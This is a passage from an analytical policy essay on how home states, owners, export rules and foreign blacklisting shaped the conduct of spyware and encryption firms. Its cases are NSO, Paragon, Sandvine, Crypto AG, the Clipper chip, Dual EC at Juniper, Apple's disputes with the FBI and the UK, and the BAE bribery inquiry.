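The Polish case supports this view to some extent. Poland bought the same product from the same foreign company throughout, but prosecutors did little under one government and brought charges under the next, so hosting or ownership can't explain the difference. Similarly, Greece's independent authorities obtained records and documents about the affair, while the bodies under government control found little or kept their findings secret.

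In Spain, Calama pursued the case and reopened it when new information arrived, but had no power to make Israel answer, and better Spanish courts could not have solved that problem. Israel was able to investigate NSO, as the police inquiry had shown. It seems to have been willing to do so for Israeli citizens but not for foreign ministers, which fits the distinction between misuse by the home state and misuse by client governments.

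Hosting a spyware vendor may also contribute to weak enforcement. A state that hosts a vendor often becomes its customer, and then has something to hide when the vendor gets into trouble. If Cypriot agencies did buy from Dilian's companies, a full trial could have exposed their own dealings.

Bitzios, a Greek shareholder, for a time held 35 percent of Intellexa through a Cypriot firm. In August 2022 he registered a transfer, dated 19 months earlier, of the shares to Intellexa's parent company. Greece's parliamentary committee could have asked him who was using Predator, but its majority refused to call him as a witness.

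## What happened when owners or licensing rules changed

Investors buy and sell spyware companies fairly often, usually without moving the engineers or the head office. As in the imagined purchase of Larkmoor, the company then has a new owner but the same licensing authority. Sometimes a government changes the licensing rules while the owner stays the same. Comparing a firm's conduct before and after either kind of change avoids many of the differences that make comparisons between countries less reliable.

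Comparing misuse before and after a sale can still mislead. Suppose researchers find ten abusive customers of Larkmoor in the two years before a sale and six in the two years after it. If the number fell by 30 percent at similar firms that weren't sold, Larkmoor's would probably have fallen to seven without the sale, which leaves a difference of one rather than four. Attacks also become public some time after they happen, so one reported under a new owner may have occurred under the old one.

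### NSO Group's owners

NSO has changed hands several times under the same regulator. An American private equity firm took control in 2014, and European private equity investors followed in 2019. From March 2023, NSO co-founder Omri Lavie held the shares through a Luxembourg holding company, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. In October 2025, an American group led by Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought a controlling stake for tens of millions of dollars.

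Israel kept its licensing power throughout. The 2025 sale of NSO needed approval from the Israeli defence ministry's export control agency. NSO's spokesperson said afterwards that the headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel, under Israeli supervision, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

Reports of Pegasus misuse continued when ownership changed. Rwanda was already using the spyware against dissidents under the American owners, and the Polish senator Krzysztof Brejza was attacked in 2019, the year the Europeans took over. In 2021 it emerged that operators had targeted about a dozen American officials abroad, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in *NSO Group Acquired*. Nobody has counted Pegasus victims under each owner, so misuse could have risen or fallen modestly without anyone noticing.

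There is also some doubt about which states licensed NSO's exports. Bromley and Maletta note that in September 2019 NSO's new European owner, Novalpina Capital, claimed the company also had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, and that both states denied it.

It is equally unclear what an owner of NSO could learn about its customers. On 2 December 2026 Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, alleged that NSO had full access to what the previous government collected with Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company has said in the past that only its clients can see such material. Tusk is hardly neutral, since he is a rival of that government and was one of the people it listened to. But Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and monitors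 customers' systems. No independent auditor has settled the matter.

The Polish case does not help the argument for ownership, whether or not NSO could see what the agencies were doing. If it could, its owners were in a position to discover the abuse but did not stop it. If it could not, owning the company gave them little more knowledge of misuse than they could have got from the press.

### The argument for American owners

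Supporters of the 2025 sale might say that American ownership keeps a dangerous tool away from adversaries and lets Washington oversee it. *Washington's Pegasus Spyware Problem* (Hatami, 2025) presents this argument but rejects it. The argument deserves some weight because American investors can dismiss NSO's managers or drop a client, and Congress and American courts can put pressure on those investors more easily than on a holding company in Luxembourg.

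Hatami objects that NSO's business depends on selling to foreign governments, many of which use Pegasus for repression at home. Without binding limits on its clients, American ownership would give the company legal and political protection but wouldn't change its conduct. The American committee that screens foreign takeovers of US companies doesn't review American purchases of foreign ones, so it had no opportunity to impose such limits.

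This objection's point about missing rules is stronger than its point about political cover, which is a forecast. The sale gave American officials no say over who may buy Pegasus, and NSO itself stresses that Israel still decides. TechSpot's *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership* gives the forecast some support by connecting the relaunch with David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, but it also reports doubts that NSO's promised reforms will persuade American regulators to lift their restrictions.

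In October 2025, the month NSO was sold, an American judge barred the company from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). The judge also cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million, calling the original sum excessive. The order will complicate any later study of the new owners, because a fall in attacks through WhatsApp after that month might be due to the order rather than the change in ownership.

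### Paragon's sale and the immigration contract

Paragon, the Israeli maker of Graphite, also came under American ownership, but the US government changed soon afterwards. US agencies were interested in Graphite well before the sale. The Drug Enforcement Administration had used it by 2022, according to a New York Times report cited in Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). On 30 September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary without inviting competitors, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter to DHS re* (2024), an appeal from civil society groups.

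ICE stopped work on its spyware contract with Paragon in October 2024. The Biden White House wanted to check whether the deal complied with the 2023 executive order on commercial spyware (404 Media, *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*). That December, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon and then merged it with REDLattice, a Virginia cybersecurity company (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lawmakers ring the alarm about ICE's potential to abuse Graphite spyware*). ICE revived the contract in August 2025 and closed it on 20 January 2026.

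Donald Trump became president between the sale and the revival of the contract, so American ownership may not be what made Graphite acceptable. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* attributes the reversal to Trump. The executive order remained in force, but the new administration may have applied it more leniently, or American ownership may have eased worries about foreign access to the data. The contract papers might settle which explanation is right, but ICE heavily redacted them before releasing them to 404 Media, and it let Paragon propose some of the redactions.

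Paragon's new ownership didn't make ICE more open about how it uses spyware. In a letter to Congress on 1 April 2026, ICE (2026) said its acting head had certified that a "specific tool", which the letter did not name, posed no significant security risk and no significant risk of improper use by foreigners. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later said that ICE had signed no further contract with Paragon. It would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's products through a third party, according to an NPR report carried by WHQR (2026).

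Members of Congress complained that the April letter contained no evidence of safeguards (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response*). In a July letter, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC), asked ICE how many times it had used Graphite against Americans and said that staff had been requesting a briefing since December 2025 without receiving a substantive answer (HSGAC, 2026). These complaints concern possible misuse by a US agency, which an American owner hoping for more government contracts has little reason to expose.

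Abroad, the clearest change after the sale was the end of Paragon's contracts with Italy's two intelligence services, though the company and the Italian side each claim to have made that decision. In January 2025, the month after the sale, WhatsApp had revealed that Graphite's operators had targeted about 90 of its users. That publicity could explain the break at least as well as the change of owners.

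Paragon's owners also depend on outsiders to find misuse. The company has no technical means of detecting it, according to a WIRED investigation summarised by Sandvik (2026) in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*. Paragon cannot disable a customer's system directly either, but it says its Graphite spyware stops working within about 12 hours if the company withholds essential updates. If that is true, Paragon has considerable power to stop misuse once someone else has found it. Sandvik is wary of such assurances, because Russian authorities used a phone-extraction tool made by another company, Cellebrite, after it had cancelled their contract.

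REDLattice's chief executive is Andy Boyd, a former senior CIA official, and a former chief of staff of the US Army sits on the board of a related company. Their experience may help them know which clients to avoid, but it may also make former colleagues in government less inclined to scrutinize the companies.

Paragon's ownership may soon change again, although its research is still in Israel. REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that disclosure rules and shareholder votes would make the company more accountable, but that the listing was a bad sign for efforts to limit the spread of spyware. REDLattice and Paragon together earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 percent from the year before, and public shareholders will probably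 expect further growth.

### New rules for the same owners

The EU changed its rules without changing who owned the exporters. Its revised dual-use regulation, which took effect in September 2021, added a catch-all rule for unlisted surveillance tools and required fuller reporting. National authorities continued to decide on each licence.

Refusals barely changed until 2022 and then fell, which suggests that the revision did not make officials stricter. Meanwhile, business grew. EU governments issued 24 licences for mobile interception equipment in 2020 and 96 in 2021, and received 216 applications in 2022. For intrusion software, which includes spyware, the corresponding figures were 10, 11 and 20. However, the pandemic may have depressed sales in 2020.

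Individual decisions give the same impression. Greece licensed two exports by Intellexa in November 2021, two months after the new regulation took effect. Later, Bulgaria approved exports to Azerbaijan and Poland approved exports to Rwanda. If exporters stopped applying for doubtful sales, however, the statistics would not show that improvement.

A rule can also change where a company works without changing its customers, as FinFisher's reported move out of the Wassenaar countries suggests. A researcher who looked only at exports from the original countries would have seen an improvement.

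The EU's revision left officials free to approve the same sales as before, so its poor results are not evidence that stricter measures would fail. Home states could stop sales directly by withdrawing a vendor's licence or removing whole countries from a list of permitted buyers.

### Blacklisting by a foreign government

The United States has tried to change the conduct of foreign surveillance companies through its Entity List. A company on the list cannot receive American goods or technology without a licence, which officials will probably refuse. Listing therefore mainly threatens a company's supplies, whereas restricting its access to a market threatens its sales.

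In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, to its export blacklist, though both companies kept the same home regulator. The decision, quoted in Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), found that they had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target officials, journalists, business people, activists, academics and embassy workers. NSO replied that its compliance programme had already led it to end several contracts with agencies that misused its products.

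NSO seems to have suffered financially. The 2014 deal for control of NSO and its affiliate Circles was reportedly worth $250 million, and the 2025 buyers paid only tens of millions for NSO. But NSO was also fighting a lawsuit and owed roughly $500 million, so the listing was one of several burdens. There is less evidence that NSO treated its customers differently. It told the European Parliament's inquiry that it had ended contracts with two EU countries, but it may have done so before the listing, or because of Israel or the publicity.

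Sandvine, a Canadian company, sells deep packet inspection technology, which examines and manages internet traffic. The United States added the company to a trade restriction list in February 2024 for allegedly helping the Egyptian government target activists and dissidents, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*. American officials also said its products had enabled mass censorship and the misuse of spyware.

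The US Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the Entity List eight months after adding it. By then Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). It had also replaced its leadership, added human rights experts and set up a committee to vet its business decisions. The listing procedure probably increased the pressure to reform, because a majority of the agencies involved can add a company to the list, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

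Sandvine got new owners as well as new managers, according to a company statement on Business Wire. The new owners might have wanted to leave risky markets anyway, or the listing might have caused the change of owner. According to the statement, the reforms came after the listing, which supports the second explanation. Still, Sandvine wanted to get off the list and the Bureau wanted to show that the list worked, so both had reason to present the reforms as a success. The Bureau's announcement does not name the 56 countries or explain whether "exiting" a country means that equipment already installed there stopped working.

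### Which change mattered most

| Change | What stayed the same | Conduct afterwards | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO's sales, 2014–2025 | Israel's licensing power | Misuse reported under American and European owners | Uneven discovery of misuse |
| Paragon's sale, December 2024 | Research in Israel | Italian contracts over, ICE contract revived and then closed | WhatsApp's disclosure, a new US administration |
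| EU regulation, September 2021 | National licensing authorities | Steady, then fewer refusals | Exporters avoiding doubtful buyers |
| US listing of NSO, November 2021 | Israel's licensing power | No known withdrawal on Sandvine's scale | Lawsuit and debt |
| US listing of Sandvine, February 2024 | Main technology, Canadian base | 32 countries left, 24 in process | New owners and managers |

The clearest change came after a foreign government listed Sandvine. The timing is consistent with the listing having caused the change, the penalty was specific, and the company did what the listing agencies wanted. No change of owner had a comparable result, and if the EU's new rules have had one, outsiders can't see it.

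One success is weak evidence for a general rule, however. The United States has listed at least four surveillance groups: NSO, Candiru, Intellexa and Sandvine. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of reforming for reasons unrelated to the listing, there would be a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one would reform even if listing had no effect. The main evidence for an effect is the sequence of events at Sandvine.

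Sandvine was also probably easier to pressure into changing than a spyware vendor. Ordinary internet providers in democracies need tools to manage traffic, so Sandvine could drop its worst customers and still have a business. NSO sells hacking tools to governments, and many of its possible replacement customers would raise the same concerns. Few other states could copy the American method, because it depends on goods and technology that foreign companies find hard to replace.

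The Commerce and State departments promised to monitor whether Sandvine kept its commitments. A published list of the countries it has left, with dates, would let researchers check for themselves.

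## Historical records on encryption products

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, jointly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. They kept the purchase secret for half a century, whereas the investors who bought NSO and Paragon did so openly. Encryption machines scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and many governments used Crypto AG's to protect diplomatic and military messages.

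### What Crypto AG's owners gained

American intelligence agencies had used Crypto AG since the 1950s with its Swedish owner's agreement, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. After the purchase, they no longer needed an outside owner's consent. The company made "strong" devices but also exported "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence agency could break with a realistic amount of effort. This let the owners read messages that customers believed were secret. Swissinfo reports that the intercepted information influenced events such as the 1979 Iran hostage crisis. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993, leaving the company to the Americans.

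This is probably the purest example of what Hart and colleagues call residual control rights. The owners could decide how secure each customer's machine would be, and customers could not object because they did not know.

But controlling the product did not give the agencies control over its misuse. Suppose a government used its Crypto AG machines to coordinate the arrest of dissidents. The CIA might learn of the arrests, but because its ownership was secret, it could not openly cut off the customer or confront it with the messages without risking the operation. From the customers' point of view, the owners were misusing the machines by reading their messages.

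### What Switzerland knew

Crypto AG developed and built its devices in Switzerland and exported them from there, so the company was under Swiss jurisdiction throughout. In 1977 its former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into devices for foreign customers. The police asked the army's signals office for help. The office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. By then the police had shelved plans for a criminal investigation.

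The police looked into Crypto AG's ownership again after Iran had held Hans Bühler, one of the company's sales engineers, for nine months and accused him of spying. In 1994 they questioned Bühler and 20 other current or former employees and board members. They traced the ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with German capital. In their final report, in May 1995, they acknowledged that they had not identified the true owners. GPDel concluded that the police had used every method available to them at the time.

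The Swiss foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported devices with weak encryption. But it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. The service wanted to read messages from the weak devices itself, and it later obtained the necessary technical knowledge with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any given time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note on the matter. No defence minister learned of the operation until August 2019, when journalists were already investigating it.

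The committee considered the cooperation with the Americans legal, because Swiss law let the service and a foreign partner use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. It also found that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. In its view, the service had no right to put its interest in intelligence above the interests of the police, because that choice was for politicians to make. Swiss scholars disagree about whether the affair also violated Swiss neutrality. Swissinfo quotes an international lawyer who says it clearly did and a political scientist who thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew.

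Switzerland's intelligence service thus had the knowledge but was unwilling to share it, and the police, who had the legal power to investigate, lacked it. The earlier illustrative calculations left out this kind of failure because they treated the home state as a single actor.

The government used its export powers only when the story was about to become public. In December 2019 the economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies, apparently to avoid bad press. Two months later officials filed a criminal complaint over Crypto AG's past exports. GPDel found no legal justification for the suspension and described the complaint as an attempt to leave a political problem to the courts.

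GPDel's report contains an argument for domestic production. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could inspect the machines and influence their design. It considers this possible only with suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland. This argument concerns protection for the domestic buyer, and the same factory's foreign customers had no such protection. Buying from a Swiss manufacturer did not guarantee security either, since another one sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies. The Swiss broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec and found that its customers included the intelligence services, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with additional details. The defence ministry discovered this weakness and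 closed it.

### American limits on strong encryption

In the 1990s the US government pursued a similar aim in public. Its intelligence agencies wanted to continue reading foreign communications, and its police wanted wiretaps to remain useful. American companies dominated the software market, so restricting their exports looked like a way to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals.

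The limits depended on the length of the key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take 12 seconds for 40-bit keys, about nine days for 56-bit keys, and about 10²⁰ years for 128-bit keys.

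Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for building "recovery" features, which would let someone other than the user retrieve the key and so give the government a way to read messages.

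The Clinton administration had already tried a more direct approach at home. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a method designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. The scheme was voluntary, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make the chip a standard.

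Few customers wanted a telephone with the Clipper chip. Foreign companies had no reason to buy one when the American government held the keys, and many Americans objected too. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the part of the system that gave investigators access and still encrypt their calls. The government eventually abandoned the chip. Crypto AG had been able to sell weak machines because its customers didn't know about the weakness, but the Clipper chip's weakness was public from the start.

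### Why the limits gave way

Exporters complained that the rules cost them sales to foreign competitors. To comply, a company had to either maintain a separate, weaker version for export or sell the weaker version to everyone. Because the leading software firms were based in the United States, the US government had the legal power to impose that choice, but the firms were also well placed to lobby against it.

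The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers several court cases in which researchers argued that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the best-known case, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the code of an encryption program without a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in May 1999, but the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision. Other judges had sided with the government. The courts had therefore put the rules in legal doubt by then, but had not permanently struck them down.

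Congress also considered a bill, the PROTECT Act, that would have allowed the immediate export of strong encryption whenever foreign products offered the same strength, as a sponsor explained at a U.S. Senate hearing. The bill cleared a Senate committee but went no further. Because it would have made the availability of foreign substitutes a legal test for export, the number and quality of foreign products became a political question.

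*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), from a group at George Washington University, surveyed encryption products developed outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the survey and included American products.

| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the United States | 805 | 546 |
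| American products | Not covered | 319 |
| Countries of origin outside the United States | 35 | 54 |
| Foreign share of all products found | – | 63% |

Very few products appear in both surveys, so new products had largely replaced the old ones by 2016, and they came from more countries. The lower foreign total that year therefore doesn't mean that substitutes had become scarce.

Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export limits had done nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of products cannot establish that, because it does not show how many would have existed without the limits. The 805 products may include many that hardly anyone used, and American rules may even have helped create some of them by keeping American competitors out. The count does establish that a foreign government or a determined criminal could get encryption elsewhere.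 It is less informative about ordinary people, who mostly use whatever encryption comes with their software. The limits may well have delayed strong encryption for them.

Hoffman presented the findings to Congress on 10 June 1999. The administration announced simpler export rules on 16 September, and they took effect the following January. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the study arguably led to the changes. The three-month gap suggests a link, but industry lobbying, the Bernstein ruling and the bills in Congress that same year may also have contributed.

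The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that the government kept. Officials reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and could use a licence process to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. The government had mostly stopped trying to prevent misuse by private users abroad, but it still controlled sales to foreign governments, which are fewer and easier to identify.

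The old limits also created a lasting security flaw. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak "export-grade" keys left over from the 1990s. American users were among those at risk.

### A weakness that changed hands

Weakening a product can harm the home state's own users in another way, as happened at the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA helped develop a random number generator called Dual EC, which the US standards agency approved in 2006.

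The generator used two published constants, P and Q. It held a hidden value s, and derived its output from s × Q and its next hidden value from s × P. Anyone who knew a number d such that P = d × Q could therefore multiply the output by d, recover the next hidden value and predict what followed. Two Microsoft researchers warned in 2007 that whoever had chosen the constants might know such a number. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA knew d, though nobody has publicly proved it.

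Juniper used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, but with its own value for Q. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced that value with another. If they knew the corresponding d, they could decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper, whose customers included US government agencies, did not disclose the unauthorised code until December 2015. Later press reports linked the intruders to China, but no court has tested that attribution.

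The intruders only had to change one constant in a design that already allowed for a backdoor, so they did not need to steal a secret from the NSA. The home state had great influence over both the standard and the company, but it could not stop others from using the weakness, and it apparently did not notice for three years that someone was doing so.

### The FBI's case against Apple

The US government acted more openly in 2016. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not unlock one attacker's work iPhone, which might have erased its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. A computer could then have tried all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit passcode in well under an hour.

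The FBI was dealing with a domestic company whose headquarters and engineers were in California, and the phone's owner, a local government body, had agreed to a search. But Congress had never passed a law that clearly required a company to write such software. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple objected that the government could not force its engineers to write the software and that it would endanger other customers. Two weeks after the order, a magistrate in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case.

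No higher court settled the question. On 28 March the government dropped the San Bernardino case because somebody outside Apple had helped it open the phone. The availability of a substitute helped the state here, since the FBI no longer needed the help that a domestic manufacturer had refused to give. However, the method opened one phone and gave the government no lasting control over Apple's products.

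### The British orders

Britain, where Apple sells products but does not have its main operations, went further. In January 2025 its interior ministry, the Home Office, gave Apple a secret "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered data that customers around the world stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

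The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature. Under the standard settings, Apple holds the keys and can decrypt a customer's data if it receives a warrant. With the feature on, the keys for most data exist only on the customer's devices. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Computer Weekly describes this as a refusal to comply, while *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied. Both may be partly right. New British customers now have to leave their keys with Apple, as the Home Office presumably wanted, but the withdrawal did not meet its demand for access to the data of users elsewhere.

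Apple's home government then intervened. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Donald Trump compared the British demand to something you hear about with China. An agreement between the two countries already barred each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens in data requests. In August 2025 Gabbard said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data after months of talks involving her, Trump and Vice President JD Vance, according to Reuters' *US spy chief Gabbard says UK agreed to drop 'backdoor' mandate* (2025).

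The Home Office later issued a new notice that reportedly covers only British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain British national security cases, dismissed Apple's first claim on 6 October 2025 because circumstances had changed and both sides agreed to the dismissal. Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

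On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some press reports, so official confirmation would tell criminals and hostile states little new. They did not publish the notice or decide whether it is lawful. A hearing on its lawfulness should take place in the first half of 2027. Apple doubts that British law allows the government to regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires.

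A government spokesperson replied that the notice only requires Apple to keep giving the police the help it has given for years. The spokesperson added that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, "not ... the boardrooms of technology companies" (*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin, 2026). That principle is reasonable, but the public cannot easily tell how well the judges are controlling the government while the notice remains secret.

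So far, Britain has changed what Apple offers on its territory, which the FBI did not manage in Apple's home country. Britain's advantage came from a specific law, the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, and a customer base that Apple did not want to abandon, rather than from ownership. But Apple could treat British users differently from everyone else, and pressure from Washington helped limit the change to Britain. As of 21 November 2026, the feature was still available elsewhere. British customers who had already turned it on could also keep it for the time being, because Apple cannot turn it off for them and had set no deadline for them to do so themselves.

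### When home jurisdiction was enough

Jurisdiction or ownership gave governments the most power when they could alter a product before it reached unsuspecting customers. Secrecy made this possible at Crypto AG, but even there the power belonged to the foreign owners and, later, a few Swiss intelligence officers. A government can also obtain data fairly easily when the company holds the keys, as Apple does under iCloud's standard settings, and the location of the keys then matters more than the shareholders' nationality.

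Alternative encryption products weakened state control more than the courts did. American courts never issued a final ruling against the export limits or the FBI's request, although litigation made both harder to sustain. Foreign encryption products were available whatever those courts decided. Alternatives also limit what Britain can gain from its notice, because a criminal who loses Apple's feature can encrypt files with another program before uploading them. The state can more easily get data from people who rely on default settings, but most of them are not suspected of anything.

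## Court cases and audits of defence and surveillance firms

Courts have gone further with defence contractors and spyware vendors than they did in the American disputes over encryption. They can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing. In two prominent cases, BAE Systems and NSO Group, the heaviest penalties came from outside the company's home state, although these powers should be easiest to use there.

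### Britain's inquiry into BAE

BAE had been the British government's main contractor for arms sales to Saudi Arabia since the mid-1980s. In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and corruption in Britain, began investigating allegations that BAE had paid bribes in connection with these sales, known as the Al-Yamamah contracts. The inquiry tested whether a home state would act against its most important arms company, although bribery is not one of the three kinds of misuse defined earlier, since it concerns how a firm sells aircraft rather than what the buyer does with them.

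In October 2005 the Serious Fraud Office ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers then asked the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, to halt the inquiry. They warned that it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and that Britain would almost certainly lose its largest export contract in a decade, according to the High Court's judgment in *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008). BAE's legal director had already discussed the matter with the defence ministry's top civil servant. The cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, then repeated the commercial argument to the attorney general and added that Britain needed Saudi help against terrorism.

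The attorney general and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, rejected these arguments in January 2006 and let the inquiry continue, despite BAE's value as an exporter and its access to officials.

In July 2006 the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives told the prime minister's chief of staff that unless the investigation stopped, Saudi Arabia would not buy Typhoon fighter aircraft from Britain and would end its close intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. The campaigners who later went to court attributed the threat to Prince Bandar bin Sultan. The judges accepted this account because the government did not dispute it, but noted that the prince had not had a chance to give his own version.

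SFO staff were sceptical. Helen Garlick, the assistant director, pointed out that ministers had made the same predictions a year earlier and nothing had happened. But the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia told Wardle that "British lives on British streets" were at risk, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, urged the attorney general to reconsider. The threat to the aircraft order was also believable, because Prince Bandar had just spent a week in Paris negotiating for alternative fighters. Having other sellers to turn to usually protects a customer that loses its supplier, but in this case it also gave Saudi Arabia power over the British government.

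Wardle ended the inquiry on 14 December 2006. As in the Crypto AG affair, the home state was divided. Its investigators had the legal power and wanted to use it, while its diplomats and ministers feared the consequences.

### How the courts dealt with the threat

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged Wardle's decision. One of their arguments relied on the anti-bribery convention of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Under Article 5 of the convention, national economic interest, the possible effect on relations with another state, and the identity of the people involved must not influence an investigation.

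Wardle replied that he had given no weight to commercial interests or to relations with Saudi Arabia as such. He said he had stopped the investigation because losing Saudi help against terrorism could lead to deaths, and that he would have made the same decision even if it had been incompatible with Article 5.

This distinction is hard to maintain. Britain received Saudi intelligence because the two governments were on good terms, so almost any serious damage to relations could count as a danger to national security. If Article 5 lets investigators consider that danger, a customer government can get round the article by threatening to withhold intelligence as well as orders. If it doesn't, an investigator may have to continue a bribery case while believing that people will die as a result.

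In April 2008 the High Court ruled for the campaigners on a different ground. The judges accepted that they could not assess the security risk, but the threat was directed at the criminal justice system, which courts have a duty to protect. Anyone subject to English criminal law who made such a threat would risk prosecution for trying to pervert the course of justice. The court concluded that an official may lawfully give in to a threat only after showing a court that there was no alternative, according to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008).

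The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed this decision on 30 July 2008. Lord Bingham, who gave the main opinion, said that no earlier case supported the High Court's principle. In his view, the only question was whether Wardle had stayed within the discretion Parliament had given him. Wardle had consulted the ambassador, the SFO had considered trying to persuade the Saudis to withdraw the threat, and the attorney general had left the decision to Wardle. Lord Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale agreed with the result but called it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to give way to threats, the New Law Journal reported.

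The Lords' reasoning makes sense as a limit on what judges should decide, but it is a weak safeguard against pressure from arms customers. A government that buys weapons and supplies valuable intelligence now knows that threatening to withhold that intelligence has worked once, and a court will rarely be able to tell whether such a threat is a bluff. According to evidence before the Lords, the Saudis found it difficult to accept that the prime minister could not stop the investigation. The British government's own role as a party to the arms deals may have made this especially hard to accept.

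A prosecution of BAE might have failed anyway. The attorney general had doubts about the evidence, and BAE said that the Saudi state had approved its payments, which would have made them lawful commissions. The High Court of Justice warned that it would be unfair to assume prosecutors could have proved any offence.

### Why the United States could punish BAE

The day before the inquiry ended, Garlick had told the attorney general that American or Swiss investigators might take up the case, and the Americans did. In February 2010 BAE agreed to pay $400 million in the United States and nearly $50 million in Britain (Bennion, 2010, *BAE Will Pay $450 Million to Settle Long-Running Bribery Case*). The British part concerned BAE's accounting records for payments to a former adviser in Tanzania and was unrelated to Saudi Arabia (DefenseMirror, *BAE Systems fined 400 million in U.S*).

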